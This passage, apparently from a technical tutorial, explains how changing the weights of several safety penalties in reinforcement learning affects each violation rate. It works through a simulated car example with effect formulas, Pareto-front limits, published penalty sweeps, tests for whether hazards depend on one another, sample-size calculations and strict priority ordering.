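Here gⱼ is a row and gᵢ is a column, so their product is a single number. *TapWeight* (2024) uses the same expression for the parameter shift to tune the weights of several pretraining objectives. The expression comes from a general theorem, which *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) states in full. The theorem requires that the slope change smoothly and that the curvature table have an inverse.

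For a case small enough to check by hand, let a single number p describe how far to the left of the road the car drives. Suppose each hazard has a position that suits it best, 0 for grass, 2 for chuckholes and 7 for other cars, and each rate equals the squared distance from that position. With equal weights, the best compromise is the average, p = 3, where the rates are 9, 1 and 16. The gradients there are 6, 2 and −8, and the curvature of the sum is 6. The formula gives these effects:

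| Weight raised | Change in grass rate | Change in chuckhole rate | Change in car rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | −6.00 | −2.00 | +8.00 |
| Chuckhole | −2.00 | −0.67 | +2.67 |
| Car | +8.00 | +2.67 | −10.67 |

All the values are per unit of weight, so raising the car weight by 0.1 should raise the chuckhole rate by about 0.27. Solving the problem again with the new weight gives a rise of 0.275.

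The diagonal is always zero or negative, as the own-rate guarantee requires. Each row adds up to zero because the weights are all 1. With unequal weights, a row would add up to zero once each effect was multiplied by the weight of the rate it refers to. So for a very small change, the gain on one objective exactly balances the combined loss on the others.

The sign of each remaining entry depends on whether the two objectives pull the parameters in the same direction. The grass and chuckhole objectives both pull the car to the right of p = 3, so increasing either weight lowers both rates. The objective for other cars pulls it to the left, so increasing that weight raises the grass and chuckhole rates.

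With many parameters, comparing gradients without the curvature can give the wrong sign. If two objectives' gradients have the same sign for one parameter and opposite signs for another, and the weighted sum curves steeply along the first and gently along the second, training mostly moves the second parameter and the disagreement dominates. For example, gradients of (1, 1) and (2, −1) have a product of 2 − 1 = 1, which suggests that the two objectives help each other. With curvatures of 4 and 1 along the two parameters, the formula divides each part by its curvature and gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The effect is the negative of this, +0.5, so raising one objective's weight makes the other's rate worse.

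For a large network, the curvature is the hardest part of the formula to compute. *TapWeight* notes that the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and so relies on approximations. *Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution* (2025) studies networks that have some parameters for each task and some that all tasks share. In its version of the formula, one task affects another task's parameters only through the shared ones, as a shared-learning effect would. The paper assumes that the training objective is strictly convex, meaning it has a single lowest point and no flat stretches, which is rarely true of neural networks.

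Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, compared this kind of estimate with actual retraining. On a simple classification problem, they made very small changes by removing one training example at a time, and the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured effects. When they removed whole groups of examples or tasks, the effects often did not add up, because the influence of one depended on which others were present. A model that allowed for such interactions had a correlation with the retraining results about 25% higher than the additive methods did. A designer can therefore trust the formula for a slight adjustment to a weight, but cannot safely scale up its answer to predict the effect of a large one.

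### Why the effects should be symmetric

In the table of effects, the car weight's effect on the chuckhole rate and the chuckhole weight's effect on the car rate are both 2.67 per unit. They are equal because the curvature table is symmetric, which means that swapping i and j in the formula doesn't change the answer.

The same result follows without mentioning parameters. The lowest score that training can reach depends on the weights, and its slope in each weight is the current rate of the corresponding objective. Fornasier and colleagues prove this in general, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the equivalent result for problems with limits, where the slope is the limit minus the violation rate. The effect of weight i on rate j is therefore a second derivative of the lowest score. Because the order of the two derivatives makes no difference,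 this effect equals the effect of weight j on rate i.

The symmetry holds even when only one of two hazards can cause the other. If a collision could push the car into a chuckhole but a chuckhole hit never led to a collision, a perfectly trained policy would still show equal cross-effects for small changes of weight. If changing one weight has a large effect on the other hazard's rate, but the reverse effect is small or absent, this suggests that training is not minimising the stated sum. The designer can infer little from it about which hazard causes the other.

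A designer can draw that conclusion only if the rates are the same quantities that appear in the sum, measured in the same units, and the changes in weight are small. In the example with policies A, B and C, cutting the car weight from 1 to 0.25 adds 3 points to the chuckhole rate, but cutting the chuckhole weight from 1 to 0.25 leaves B as the best policy and the car rate unchanged. Training is perfect in both cases, and the asymmetry comes from taking large steps across a tipping point.

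### Why rates can jump

No choice of weights will produce certain policies. Suppose three policies have rates of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) on two hazards. The third is a reasonable compromise, and neither of the others beats it on both hazards. With weights u and v, the policies score 10v, 10u and 6(u + v), where lower is better. The smaller of the first two scores is at most 5(u + v), so one of the extreme policies always scores better than the compromise.

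A designer who gradually raises the first weight will therefore see no change until it passes the second weight. At that point, the first rate drops from 10 to 0 and the second jumps from 0 to 10. The own-rate guarantee holds throughout, but no setting of the weights gives a moderate result.

The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy beats on every objective. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) is a standard reference on the trouble weighted sums have in covering it. A weighted sum can reach a point on the front only if a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two objectives, can touch the front there with no achievable point on the line's or surface's better side. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) states this condition and cites Das and Dennis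 for it. If the front curves inward, toward worse outcomes, along its whole length, a weighted sum can reach only its two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) illustrates for two objectives.

Varying the weights can recover the whole front when the set of attainable rates, together with all worse rates, is convex. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for this, that the set of choices and every objective are convex. That condition usually fails in the design of physical structures, which the study concerns, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for neural network policies. Route planning has similar gaps. According to *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009), the front is often discontinuous in control problems, and evenly spaced weights often produce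 very unevenly spaced outcomes.

*Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) shows that optimizing with fixed weights may fail to find a solution to a constrained problem, but any solution it does find is correct.

### What mixing policies changes

Suppose the system may choose a policy at random. Tossing a coin before each run to decide between (0, 10) and (10, 0) gives average rates of (5, 5), which is better than (6, 6) on both hazards. The compromise policy is then no longer on the front, so the weighted sum's failure to select it is not a flaw.

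Even with mixing, the designer can't use weights to select a moderate result. At equal weights, both extreme policies and every mixture of them score the same, so nothing steers training towards the even mixture. At any other weights, one of the extremes scores highest. Klemenc and Scagliotti work through the same situation with a front that is a straight line. Every point on the line is optimal at one ratio of weights, and only an endpoint is optimal at any other ratio.

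As a remedy, they also describe penalising a power of each rate, measured from the lowest value the rate can reach. With squares and equal weights, the policies (0, 10) and (10, 0) each have a penalty of 100, while (6, 6) has the lowest penalty, 72. If the designer allows mixtures and squares the average rates, a weight ratio of 3 to 1 gives average rates of 2.5 and 7.5, and changing the ratio moves the result gradually along the line between (0, 10) and (10, 0).

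Whether a mixture is acceptable depends on the application. An average of (5, 5) may come from a car that drives on the grass a great deal in half of its runs and hits many chuckholes in the other half. People who need moderate behaviour in every run may still prefer (6, 6), and they would then need a score that also penalises bad individual runs.

### Published penalty sweeps

In a penalty sweep, researchers train the same system with a range of penalties and compare the results. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports one for DroneCircle, a simulated drone task in which the system learns from recorded flights. The researchers trained the system with five fixed penalties under each of three limits on unsafe behaviour. The table gives the amount of unsafe behaviour as a multiple of the limit, so a value above 1 means the limit was exceeded.

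| Limit | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest | 18.18 | 16.52 | 2.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Middle | 4.54 | 4.33 | 2.80 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Loosest | 2.27 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The cost never rises from one column to the next, which is consistent with the guarantee for increasing penalties. However, no fixed penalty brought the cost close to the limit. Each one either exceeded the limit by at least 88% or used no more than 8% of it. The researchers found that the weak penalties had little effect and the strong ones sacrificed reward. Five settings are too few to show whether the cost jumps or falls steeply between penalties 2 and 3. Trying more values between those two would help only in the second case.

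A wider search can run into the same difficulty. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed penalties from 0.3 to 1,000, each roughly three times the one before. The goal was to find the penalty with the lowest violation rate among those that did not clearly reduce the system's return. In one environment, CarGoal, none of the tested values met that condition, so the paper used 0.3, whose return came closest to meeting it.

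Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an undated article, describes penalty sweeps on a grid of growing cell patterns that an agent should avoid disturbing. When the agent's task was to remove certain patterns, changing the penalty made little difference as long as it stayed small. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly and side effects soon fell almost to zero, because the agent stopped attempting the task. The article reports no useful middle setting and notes that both safety and performance suffered during the transition. If side effects increased there as the penalty rose, training can't have been finding the best policies.

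In the same article, agents that had to find an exit caused fewer side effects under larger penalties, but the side effects were still substantial. Every level had a region of robust patterns where disturbances soon disappeared, and no agent reliably learned to go through it instead of the fragile region. A larger weight can make a safer route score better, but training may still not find it.

### Where the guarantee fails

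The proof assumes the best policy at each set of weights, and real training gets only near it. Suppose each policy's score is within some error of the lowest possible score. Repeating the proof with that allowance shows that an objective's own rate can rise by as much as

(error before + error after) / (increase in weight)

If both errors are 0.5 and the weight goes up by 1, the rate could rise by 1 point. If the weight goes up by only 0.1, the rate could rise by 10 points. The smooth formula and the symmetry check need small changes in weight, but training error can most easily reverse the effect of small changes. Measurement error adds to the problem, because the guarantee applies to true average rates and a test estimates them from a limited number of runs.

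*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) reports enough numbers to show the effects of imperfect training. The researchers trained a simulated household robot with a network that takes the weights as an input, so one network can behave differently for each set of weights. In one task, the robot had to get as far as possible from its starting point, and the researchers scored it on time efficiency, exploration and safety. They tested equal weights, then made each weight in turn three times the others. The table shows the change in each score compared with equal weights. Higher scores are better here, and each objective has its own normalised scale.

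| Weight tripled | Change in time efficiency | Change in exploration | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | +0.073 | +0.069 | +0.041 |
| Exploration | −0.071 | +0.448 | −0.433 |
| Safety | +0.035 | −0.138 | +0.254 |

Each objective improved when its own weight rose, as the guarantee predicts. But perfect training could not have produced the first row. When the time weight was tripled, all three scores improved, and the robot's success rate rose from 0.700 to 0.728. The new behaviour was therefore better than the equal-weights behaviour even when scored with equal weights, so the network trained with equal weights had not found the best behaviour for them. Alternatively, the differences in the first row may be noise, since they are small and come from 100 test episodes.

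The results in the table also fail the symmetry check. Increasing the weight on time improved exploration, but increasing the weight on exploration reduced time efficiency. Normalising the scores can't explain the mismatch, because it changes the size of an effect but not its sign. But tripling a weight is a large change, so the mismatch is weaker evidence of poor training than the first row is.

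Hwang and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each priority in a second task, finding an object. The policy with four times the weight on path efficiency scored 0.515 on that objective, below the 0.581 of an ordinary baseline. The researchers suggest that four may have been the wrong multiple. But under the guarantee, no multiple above 1 could lower the score if both policies were the best for their weights and the baseline used the same reward with equal weights. Imperfect training, noise or a baseline with a somewhat different reward is a more likely explanation.

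Training can also settle at a local minimum, where no small adjustment helps but a quite different policy would score better. The smooth formula still works if a slight change in weight shifts the system but leaves it in the same local minimum. The own-rate guarantee may fail if training restarts from scratch and settles in a different one.

Even with perfect training, raising the penalty on a quantity guarantees only that this quantity will not increase. Suppose the score penalises the number of collisions per run, and a higher penalty makes the car drive more slowly. The car might then hit 3 of the 10 cars it passes, where before it hit 4 of 20. Collisions per run have fallen from 4 to 3, but the rate per encounter has risen from 20% to 30%. A designer who cares about the rate per encounter has to include it in the score or check it separately.

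Finally, the guarantee applies to weights in a reward and not to justification weights, although a related result holds for those. For each comparison, the training loss from the Bradley–Terry formula can be rearranged as

loss = −log(1 − P) − w × gap

where P is the predicted chance that a person prefers the better clip, w is the justification weight and gap is the better clip's lead in score. The weight multiplies the lead, so the same proof applies. Raising the weight for one reason can't reduce the total lead that the best-fitting reward model gives to the preferred clips in those comparisons. This concerns scores on recorded clips, though. The car's violation rates depend on what the planner does with the scores in new situations, and no theorem connects the two. That is why the small rise in grass driving that Kazantzidis and colleagues saw after raising a low safety weight doesn't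 contradict the guarantee.

Comparisons can also leave the designer unsure of the reward weights. Hwang and colleagues assumed that a person's preferences follow a weighted sum and tried to recover the weights from the person's choices. They scored how closely the recovered weights matched weights set by human experts, with 1 meaning identical proportions. The score was 0.358 after 50 comparisons between pairs of runs and 0.897 after 500. When people instead compared two groups of two runs each, 25 comparisons were enough to reach 0.935.

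## Testing whether safety objectives depend on each other

Kazantzidis and colleagues found justification weights simple to use when hazards are independent and harder to set when they are not. To apply this finding, a designer has to find out which hazards are independent. "Independent" has at least three meanings, and two hazards can be independent in one sense but not in another.

### Three meanings of independence

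Two objectives have independent gradients if a small training step that lowers one objective's violation rate leaves the other's unchanged. Two hazards are causally independent if a violation of one kind never makes a violation of the other kind more or less likely.

Preferential independence holds if the choices that people judging the behaviour make about some objectives don't depend on the level of the others. For example, a passenger might accept the car hitting one more pothole to avoid 20 steps of driving on the grass. Under preferential independence, the passenger would make the same trade whether or not the car had also hit another car.

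Preferential independence determines whether a weighted sum can represent someone's preferences. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) restates a result from Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives. With three or more objectives, a score that adds up one term per objective can match a person's preferences if and only if every group of objectives is preferentially independent of the rest.

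The result guarantees that some additive score exists, but adding the raw measurements may be wrong. Smith and Dyer give the example of a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a factor for consumption. The trade-off between any two of these factors doesn't depend on the third, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. An analyst who asks about each factor separately and adds the answers without taking logarithms can rank the options wrongly.

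When outcomes are uncertain, adding separate values requires a stricter condition, which Bacchus and Grove (2013) call additive independence in *Graphical models for preference and utility*. Preferences must depend only on how likely each outcome is by itself, not on how often outcomes occur together. They describe a person who assigns a value of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. If all four cases are equally likely, the average value is 2. If the person has a 50% chance of both and a 50% chance of neither, the average is 2.5. Health and wealth each have a 50% chance in both situations, so a weighted sum of the two chances would not reflect the difference.

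A weighted sum of violation rates also can't show whether one violation depends on another. Two policies with equal collision rates and equal chuckhole rates get the same score, even if one car hits chuckholes only after a crash and the other only on quiet stretches of road. Kazantzidis and colleagues use a labelling rule that isn't additive, because it counts only the most severe reason.

Each of these invented cases fails exactly one kind of independence:

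| Case | Gradients | Causes | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems control a car's headlights and its speed. Speeding without lights is far worse than the two faults added together. | Independent | Independent | Dependent |
| Steering around chuckholes takes the car onto the grass. Hitting a chuckhole never does. The owner pays a fixed cost for each violation. | Dependent | Independent | Independent |
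| Collisions push the car into chuckholes, but steering wide of other cars leads to just as many chuckhole hits as it prevents. The owner pays a fixed cost for each violation. | Independent | Dependent | Independent |

In the last case, suppose steering wider prevents ten collisions, two of which would have pushed the car into a chuckhole, but also takes the car over two chuckholes it would have missed. The chuckhole rate stays the same, so a designer who looked only at the rates or the gradients would conclude that the hazards are unrelated. If the car later learned to avoid collisions by braking instead, the two effects would no longer cancel out and the link would become visible.

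### Conflicting, redundant and independent constraints

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classify pairs of safety constraints by the angle between their gradients. They use the cosine of the angle:

cosine = (g₁ · g₂) / (length of g₁ × length of g₂)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two violation rates, and g₁ · g₂ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For positive cut-offs σ, κ and η, two constraints are:

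- **conflicting** if the cosine is −σ or lower
- **redundant** if the cosine is κ or higher
- **independent** if the cosine lies between −η and η

The designer chooses the cut-offs, and some pairs may fit none of the definitions. For example, if σ and κ are 0.5 and η is 0.1, a pair with a cosine of 0.3 has no label.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a car that has to stay in its lane, avoid other vehicles and keep above a minimum speed. In the situation they draw, lane-keeping and collision avoidance are redundant, while lane-keeping and the minimum speed conflict. "Redundant" here means that, for the current policy, both constraints push the parameters in almost the same direction, not that the designer could drop one of them.

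The relation between two objectives can change as the policy changes. In the earlier example, where a single number p gives the car's position, the grass rate was lowest at p = 0 and the chuckhole rate at p = 2. At p = 3, both gradients are positive and their cosine is 1, so the objectives are redundant. At p = 1, the grass gradient is 2 and the chuckhole gradient is −2, so the cosine is −1 and the objectives conflict. The car is then between the two lowest points, and moving it toward one moves it away from the other.

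The cosine also depends on the model's parametrisation. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) notes that the similarity between tasks depends heavily on this as well as on the current parameter values. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (2, −1) have a cosine of 0.32. If the designer measures the second parameter in units twice as large, the second entry of each gradient doubles, giving (1, 2) and (2, −2). The cosine is then −0.32, although every policy behaves exactly as before.

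### What to look for

Suppose a designer lowers the weight on collisions and wants to know why the chuckhole rate changes. Four tests can help: retraining with one weight changed, comparing gradients, counting how often one kind of violation follows another, and disabling the physical effect of a collision in simulation. The table shows the usual pattern of results for each possible cause.

| Cause of the change | Chuckhole rate | Gradient cosine | Chuckhole hits just after a collision | If collisions no longer push the car |
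|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | Rises | Positive | Many more | The change disappears |
| Common cause, such as speeding | Rises | Positive | Perhaps a few more | The change remains |
| Competition | Falls | Negative | Few | The change remains |
| Shared-learning effect | Either | Either | Few | The change remains |

Real cases can mix several causes, and as the example with the wide steering showed, two of them can cancel.

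### Test 1: vary one weight at a time

The designer trains a reference system, then retrains it once for each weight, changing only that weight and keeping the data, length of training and test tracks the same. The designer then tabulates every violation rate and the task return, with one row per change. With both chuckholes and cars on the track, Kazantzidis and colleagues compared seven settings with their reference. Six of them form a sweep of this kind because each lowers a single weight.

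Of the four tests, only this one measures spillover directly. It also lets the designer check whether the cross-effects are symmetric, as they should be for small changes if the model is trained well on a weighted sum. But it can't show why a rate changed. With justification weights, for instance, it can't separate carry-over from the effect of weaker labels on clips that show both kinds of hit.

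The designer should try at least two sizes of change, because the direction of the effect can depend on the size. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on a target task together with other tasks, and varied the weight on the other tasks. When the target was to recognise objects in paintings, a small weight on the other tasks improved accuracy and a large one reduced it. When the target was to recognise quick drawings, every weight they tried reduced accuracy. A designer who tested only a large weight would have concluded in both cases that the other tasks reduce accuracy.

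Changing one weight at a time can also miss effects that appear only when two weights change together. If the designer plans to change two at once, that combination needs its own row.

### Test 2: compare the gradients

Comparing gradients takes much less compute because it needs no retraining. The designer takes a trained or partly trained policy, estimates the gradient of each violation rate and computes the cosine between every pair of gradients. The relation between objectives changes with the policy, so the designer should repeat this at several points in training.

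Both gradients should come from the same driving runs. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) argues that gradient comparisons reveal how tasks are related only if the tasks share training examples. Otherwise, the gradients may differ only because the data differ. The paper reports a correlation of 0.71 between gradient similarity and the benefit of training tasks together, but notes that tasks in MoleculeNet, a standard chemistry benchmark, share fewer than 5% of their examples. A designer who computed the chuckhole gradient on a track without cars and the car gradient on a track without chuckholes could not tell whether the gradients differed because of the objectives or because of the tracks.

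The training method can also affect how similar two objectives' gradients are. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) analyses language models under the assumption that each example's gradient combines a direction common to all tasks with a smaller part of its own. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, averages these gradients. The average keeps the common direction, so the cosine between two tasks' gradients stays above a positive minimum. Some reinforcement learning methods instead weight each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the average for its group. These weights add up to zero, so the common direction cancels and only the smaller parts can make the gradients similar. Two objectives could therefore look redundant under supervised fine-tuning but independent under reinforcement learning, and a designer shouldn't use the same cut-offs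 for both methods.

Even a careful comparison of gradients may predict spillover poorly. Jiang and colleagues started from the same half-trained network each time, took one training step with the other tasks included and measured the effect on the target task. They found no strong correlation between this effect and the cosine between the gradients, and the harm was sometimes greater when the gradients agreed closely. They also replaced the other tasks with a penalty on large parameters, a common way to prevent overfitting. The penalty could improve results on new images even when its gradient conflicted with the target task's. They explain that a conflicting gradient slows progress on the training data but can keep the network from fitting those data too closely.

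Learning one task can also hurt another when the cosine between them is near zero. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), networks learned to predict the hardness and electrical resistivity of alloys together. The cosine between the two tasks averaged −0.0002 over five training runs, with a spread of 0.028, but learning resistivity made the hardness predictions worse. As the number of resistivity examples grew from 5,000 to 25,000, the share of the variation in hardness that the network explained fell from 0.87 to 0.76. The growing imbalance between the datasets, which a cosine doesn't measure, may explain the drop.

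The gradient test is most useful for choosing which safety objectives' weights to vary first. It can't distinguish carry-over from a common cause, because slowing down may reduce both collisions and pothole hits in either case.

### Test 3: count what follows each violation

The designer records the time of every violation in the test runs, then counts how often a violation of one kind follows a violation of another kind within a few steps. The designer should fix the length of this window before looking at the results, because almost any two violations will fall within a long enough window.

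Suppose a designer lowers the car weight and tests the reference system and the new one for 100 runs each. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, and a chuckhole hit counts as following a collision if it comes within ten steps. The log is invented:

| | Reference | Lower car weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuckholes passed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Collisions | 20 | 160 | +140 |
| All chuckhole hits | 100 | 130 | +30 |
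| Hits that follow a collision | 5 | 40 | +35 |
| Other hits | 95 | 90 | −5 |

Total chuckhole hits rose by 30. Hits that followed a collision rose by 35 and other hits fell by 5, so carry-over from collisions accounts for the whole rise. In both systems, a quarter of collisions led to a chuckhole hit, so collisions became more frequent but no more likely to push the car into a chuckhole. Raising the chuckhole weight would be a poor remedy, because the car steers around chuckholes as well as it did before.

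Some of the 40 hits would have happened without the push. The other 90 hits are spread over 100,000 steps, so about 0.9% of ten-step windows should contain one by chance. For the 160 windows that follow a collision, that gives one or two chance hits, too few to change the conclusion.

Chuckhole hits could also rise from 100 to 130 because they share a cause with collisions. Suppose the lower car weight makes the car drive faster, and the higher speed leads to more collisions and more chuckhole hits. Hits that follow a collision might then rise only from 5 to 8, while the other hits rise from 95 to 122. The designer would then look for the cause in how the car drives. Yao and colleagues expect a similar link in their robot tasks, where high speed can lead to both collisions and boundary crossings.

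Counting how often chuckhole hits follow collisions works less well when a common cause of both comes and goes. If the car speeds only on certain stretches, collisions and chuckhole hits will cluster there, and many hits will follow a collision even if no collision pushes the car into a chuckhole. The designer can check whether chuckhole hits are more common after collisions than after moments when the car was driving at the same speed on a similar stretch but hit nothing. The designer can also count how often collisions follow chuckhole hits. A common cause tends to produce both orders, whereas a one-way push adds only chuckhole hits that come after collisions. This clue is weaker in Obstacle Car Racing, where chuckholes also seem to cause collisions.

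The count also misses delayed effects. A collision might leave the car facing the wrong way and cause it to hit a pothole 50 steps later, well outside the window.

### Test 4: disable the effect in simulation

In a simulator, the designer can remove the suspected cause. The designer keeps the trained policy fixed and changes the simulation so that it still records each collision but no longer pushes the car sideways. The policy then drives the same tracks, and the designer compares the chuckhole rates with and without the push.

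In the invented log, chuckhole hits might fall from 100 to 96 for the reference system and from 130 to 92 for the system with the lower car weight. The rise of 30 would be gone, which would confirm carry-over. If speeding were the cause, the totals might instead be 97 and 124, and most of the rise would remain.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) makes the general case for intervening. In a simulated world of grass and sand, the paper examined whether an agent chose its destination by the location of a reward or by the type of floor. Watching the agent was not enough to tell, so the researchers changed the reward's location and the floor type independently and recorded where the agent went.

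Kazantzidis and colleagues ran a related check by testing their reference system on a track without obstacles. It drove well, apart from a few lapses onto the grass that they attribute to flaws in the learned simulator. Because the test removed both the chuckholes and the other cars, it can't show whether one leads to the other. To test that, they would need to keep both hazards and switch off only the push.

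The intervention has to remove only the sideways push from a collision. If the designer lets the car pass straight through other cars, the car also keeps its speed, covers more track and meets more chuckholes. The result also depends on how realistically the simulator models collisions.

With the policy fixed, the test measures only what collisions do on the road. A system trained where collisions push it into chuckholes may learn to avoid collisions for that reason, and measuring this influence requires retraining without the push. The test also cannot distinguish a shared-learning effect from a common cause or competition, because all three remain without the push. To look for a shared-learning effect, the designer could retrain with a separate network for each objective and see whether the spillover shrinks.

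### Check the denominators

A change in exposure can look like spillover. Suppose that, after a change to the car weight, the car covers more track, passing 1,300 chuckholes instead of 1,000 and hitting 130 instead of 100. Hits rise by 30%, and so does the rate per step if the runs have the same number of steps. But the car still hits 10% of the chuckholes it passes, so it is no worse at avoiding them.

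The number of hits per trip still matters to a passenger who pays for a damaged wheel, so the designer should count violations and opportunities separately.

Rates per encounter can also mislead if the mix of encounters changes. Suppose the car hits 5% of chuckholes on straights and 20% on bends. If 100 of the 1,000 chuckholes it passes are on bends, it hits 65 in total, or 6.5%. If a faster car gets further round the track and 400 of its 1,000 chuckholes are on bends, it hits 110, or 11%, even though its skill on each kind of road is the same. Comparing straights and bends separately avoids mistaking this increase for a loss of skill.

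### How much testing is enough

Small rises take a lot of data to detect. A standard formula gives the number of encounters needed for each weight setting:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

Here p and q are the two true rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists). To detect a rise from 5% to 8%, the designer needs about 1,060 independent encounters per setting. Detecting a rise half as large, from 5% to 6.5%, takes about 3,800.

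If a run contains ten chuckholes, 1,060 encounters take 106 runs. The ten runs per model in the driving experiments would provide only about 100 encounters, enough to detect a rise from 5% to about 17%. The designer usually needs more runs than the formula gives, because encounters in the same run are not independent. For example, a car that has just hit one chuckhole may approach the next one badly. If the correlation between encounters in a run is 0.1, the number needed rises from 1,060 to about 2,000.

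Testing many rates also produces false alarms. A sweep of four weights and three violation rates involves 12 comparisons. If no weight had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 46%. The designer can reduce this risk by naming the most important comparisons in advance or by retesting any surprising result on new data.

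Testing one trained system, even over a million encounters, can't replace repeated training. In one of Yao and colleagues' car tasks, a standard method averaged 5.57 times its safety limit, with a spread of 12.24. They trained the system five times and tested each version for 20 episodes. If the spread is the standard deviation across the five versions, one of them must have reached about 27 times the limit while the other four averaged about a tenth of it, so a designer who trained only once would probably have judged the method safe.

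Suppose the true chuckhole rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the designer trains once per setting, the difference between two settings will have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points from run-to-run variation alone, which is nearly as large as a rise from 5% to 8%. To detect that rise with 80% power, the designer would need about seven training runs per setting, even with unlimited encounters in each run. Using the same random starting points for both settings may reduce that number if each starting point affects both settings similarly.

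### The sweep as an acceptance test

The same table can serve as the acceptance test for any new weights. Before training, the designer writes down the highest acceptable value for each violation rate and the lowest acceptable return. The designer then trains several systems with the new weights and measures every violation rate, including those for objectives whose weights did not change. The designer should test on new tracks, because weights that did best on one set of tracks probably did so partly by luck.

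A new setting should pass only if the data rule out an unacceptable rate. Finding no significant rise in the sweep isn't enough, since a very small test would rarely detect one. Suppose the highest acceptable chuckhole rate is 7% and the measured rate is 5%. With 1,060 independent encounters, the 95% confidence interval reaches up to about 6.3%, so the setting passes. With 100 encounters, it reaches about 9.3%, and the designer needs more data before accepting the weights.

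The designer should also retrain with each new weight moved slightly up and then slightly down. If a small move causes a large change in some rate, the weights lie near a tipping point, and a minor change in the data or the traffic could have the same effect. The designer should repeat the sweep after any change to the simulator, the hazards or the training method, because the relations between the objectives may also have changed.

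Passing this test means that training with these weights usually produces an acceptable system. The developer still needs to test each system it plans to release, since that system could be the one in five that is unacceptable.

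## Ranking objectives that do not cause one another

If testing finds no sign that one hazard causes another, setting priorities becomes much simpler. The only remaining question is whether the objectives compete.

Some objectives are fully separable. A car's headlights and speed have separate controls, so one policy can have the lowest possible violation rate on both. That policy minimizes the weighted sum of the two rates for any positive weights. The weights may still affect which objective the system learns first.

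Objectives that only compete, such as steering wide of obstacles and staying off the grass, need weights to set the trade-off between them. An extra step on the grass doesn't cause a collision, so the designer only has to decide how much extra driving on grass to accept to prevent one collision. For some hazards, the designer may decide that no gain on other objectives justifies the added risk.

### How strict priority works

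Strict priority works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The designer ranks the objectives and keeps only the policies that do best on the top one. From those, the designer keeps the ones that do best on the next objective, and so on down the list.

Suppose training can produce four driving policies, with these invented results:

| Policy | Collisions per 100 cars passed | Grass steps per run | New tiles per run |
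|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 30 | 190 |
| Q | 0 | 30 | 210 |
| R | 0 | 60 | 230 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 250 |

Ranking collisions first, then grass, then progress eliminates S for its collision rate and R for its steps on grass, and Q then beats P on tiles. If grass is ranked first, S wins regardless of its collision rate.

A system can apply the same procedure to single actions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi picking up a customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h. The taxi has learned to estimate the future rule violations and future reward for each action. Stopping on the road would earn 100 points and driving at 70 km/h would earn 80, but both break a rule. Driving at 50 km/h would earn 60 and driving at 30 km/h would earn 40, and both are legal. The taxi first keeps the two legal actions, then chooses 50 km/h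 because it earns more. If every action broke a rule, the taxi would choose the one with the highest expected reward among those with the fewest expected violations.

### Priority levels and weights within a level

A designer can combine strict priority with ordinary weights. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) give each of a robot's rules a priority level and a weight. The robot applies strict priority between levels and minimises the weighted sum of violations within each level.

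In one example, a robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. It has a rule to leave with everything the person wants and a higher-priority rule against shoplifting. It buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

If both rules were instead on one level, with a weight of 3 for each stolen item and 1 for each missing item, the robot would still leave the watch behind, because the penalty would be 1 for leaving it and 3 for stealing it. If the designer raised the weight on missing items to 5, the robot would steal the watch. With the rules on separate levels, the robot would not steal it even if that weight were 1,000.

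Weights still matter within a level. In the original example, a single rule covers both items, so the robot has no reason to prefer the glasses to the watch. If the designer split that rule into two on the same level, with a weight of 2 for the glasses and 1 for the watch, the robot would always buy the glasses. For a car, the designer might put collisions on the top level, chuckholes and grass together on the next, and progress at the bottom. The designer would then only need to tune the weights for chuckholes and grass against each other.

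### When a large weight is enough

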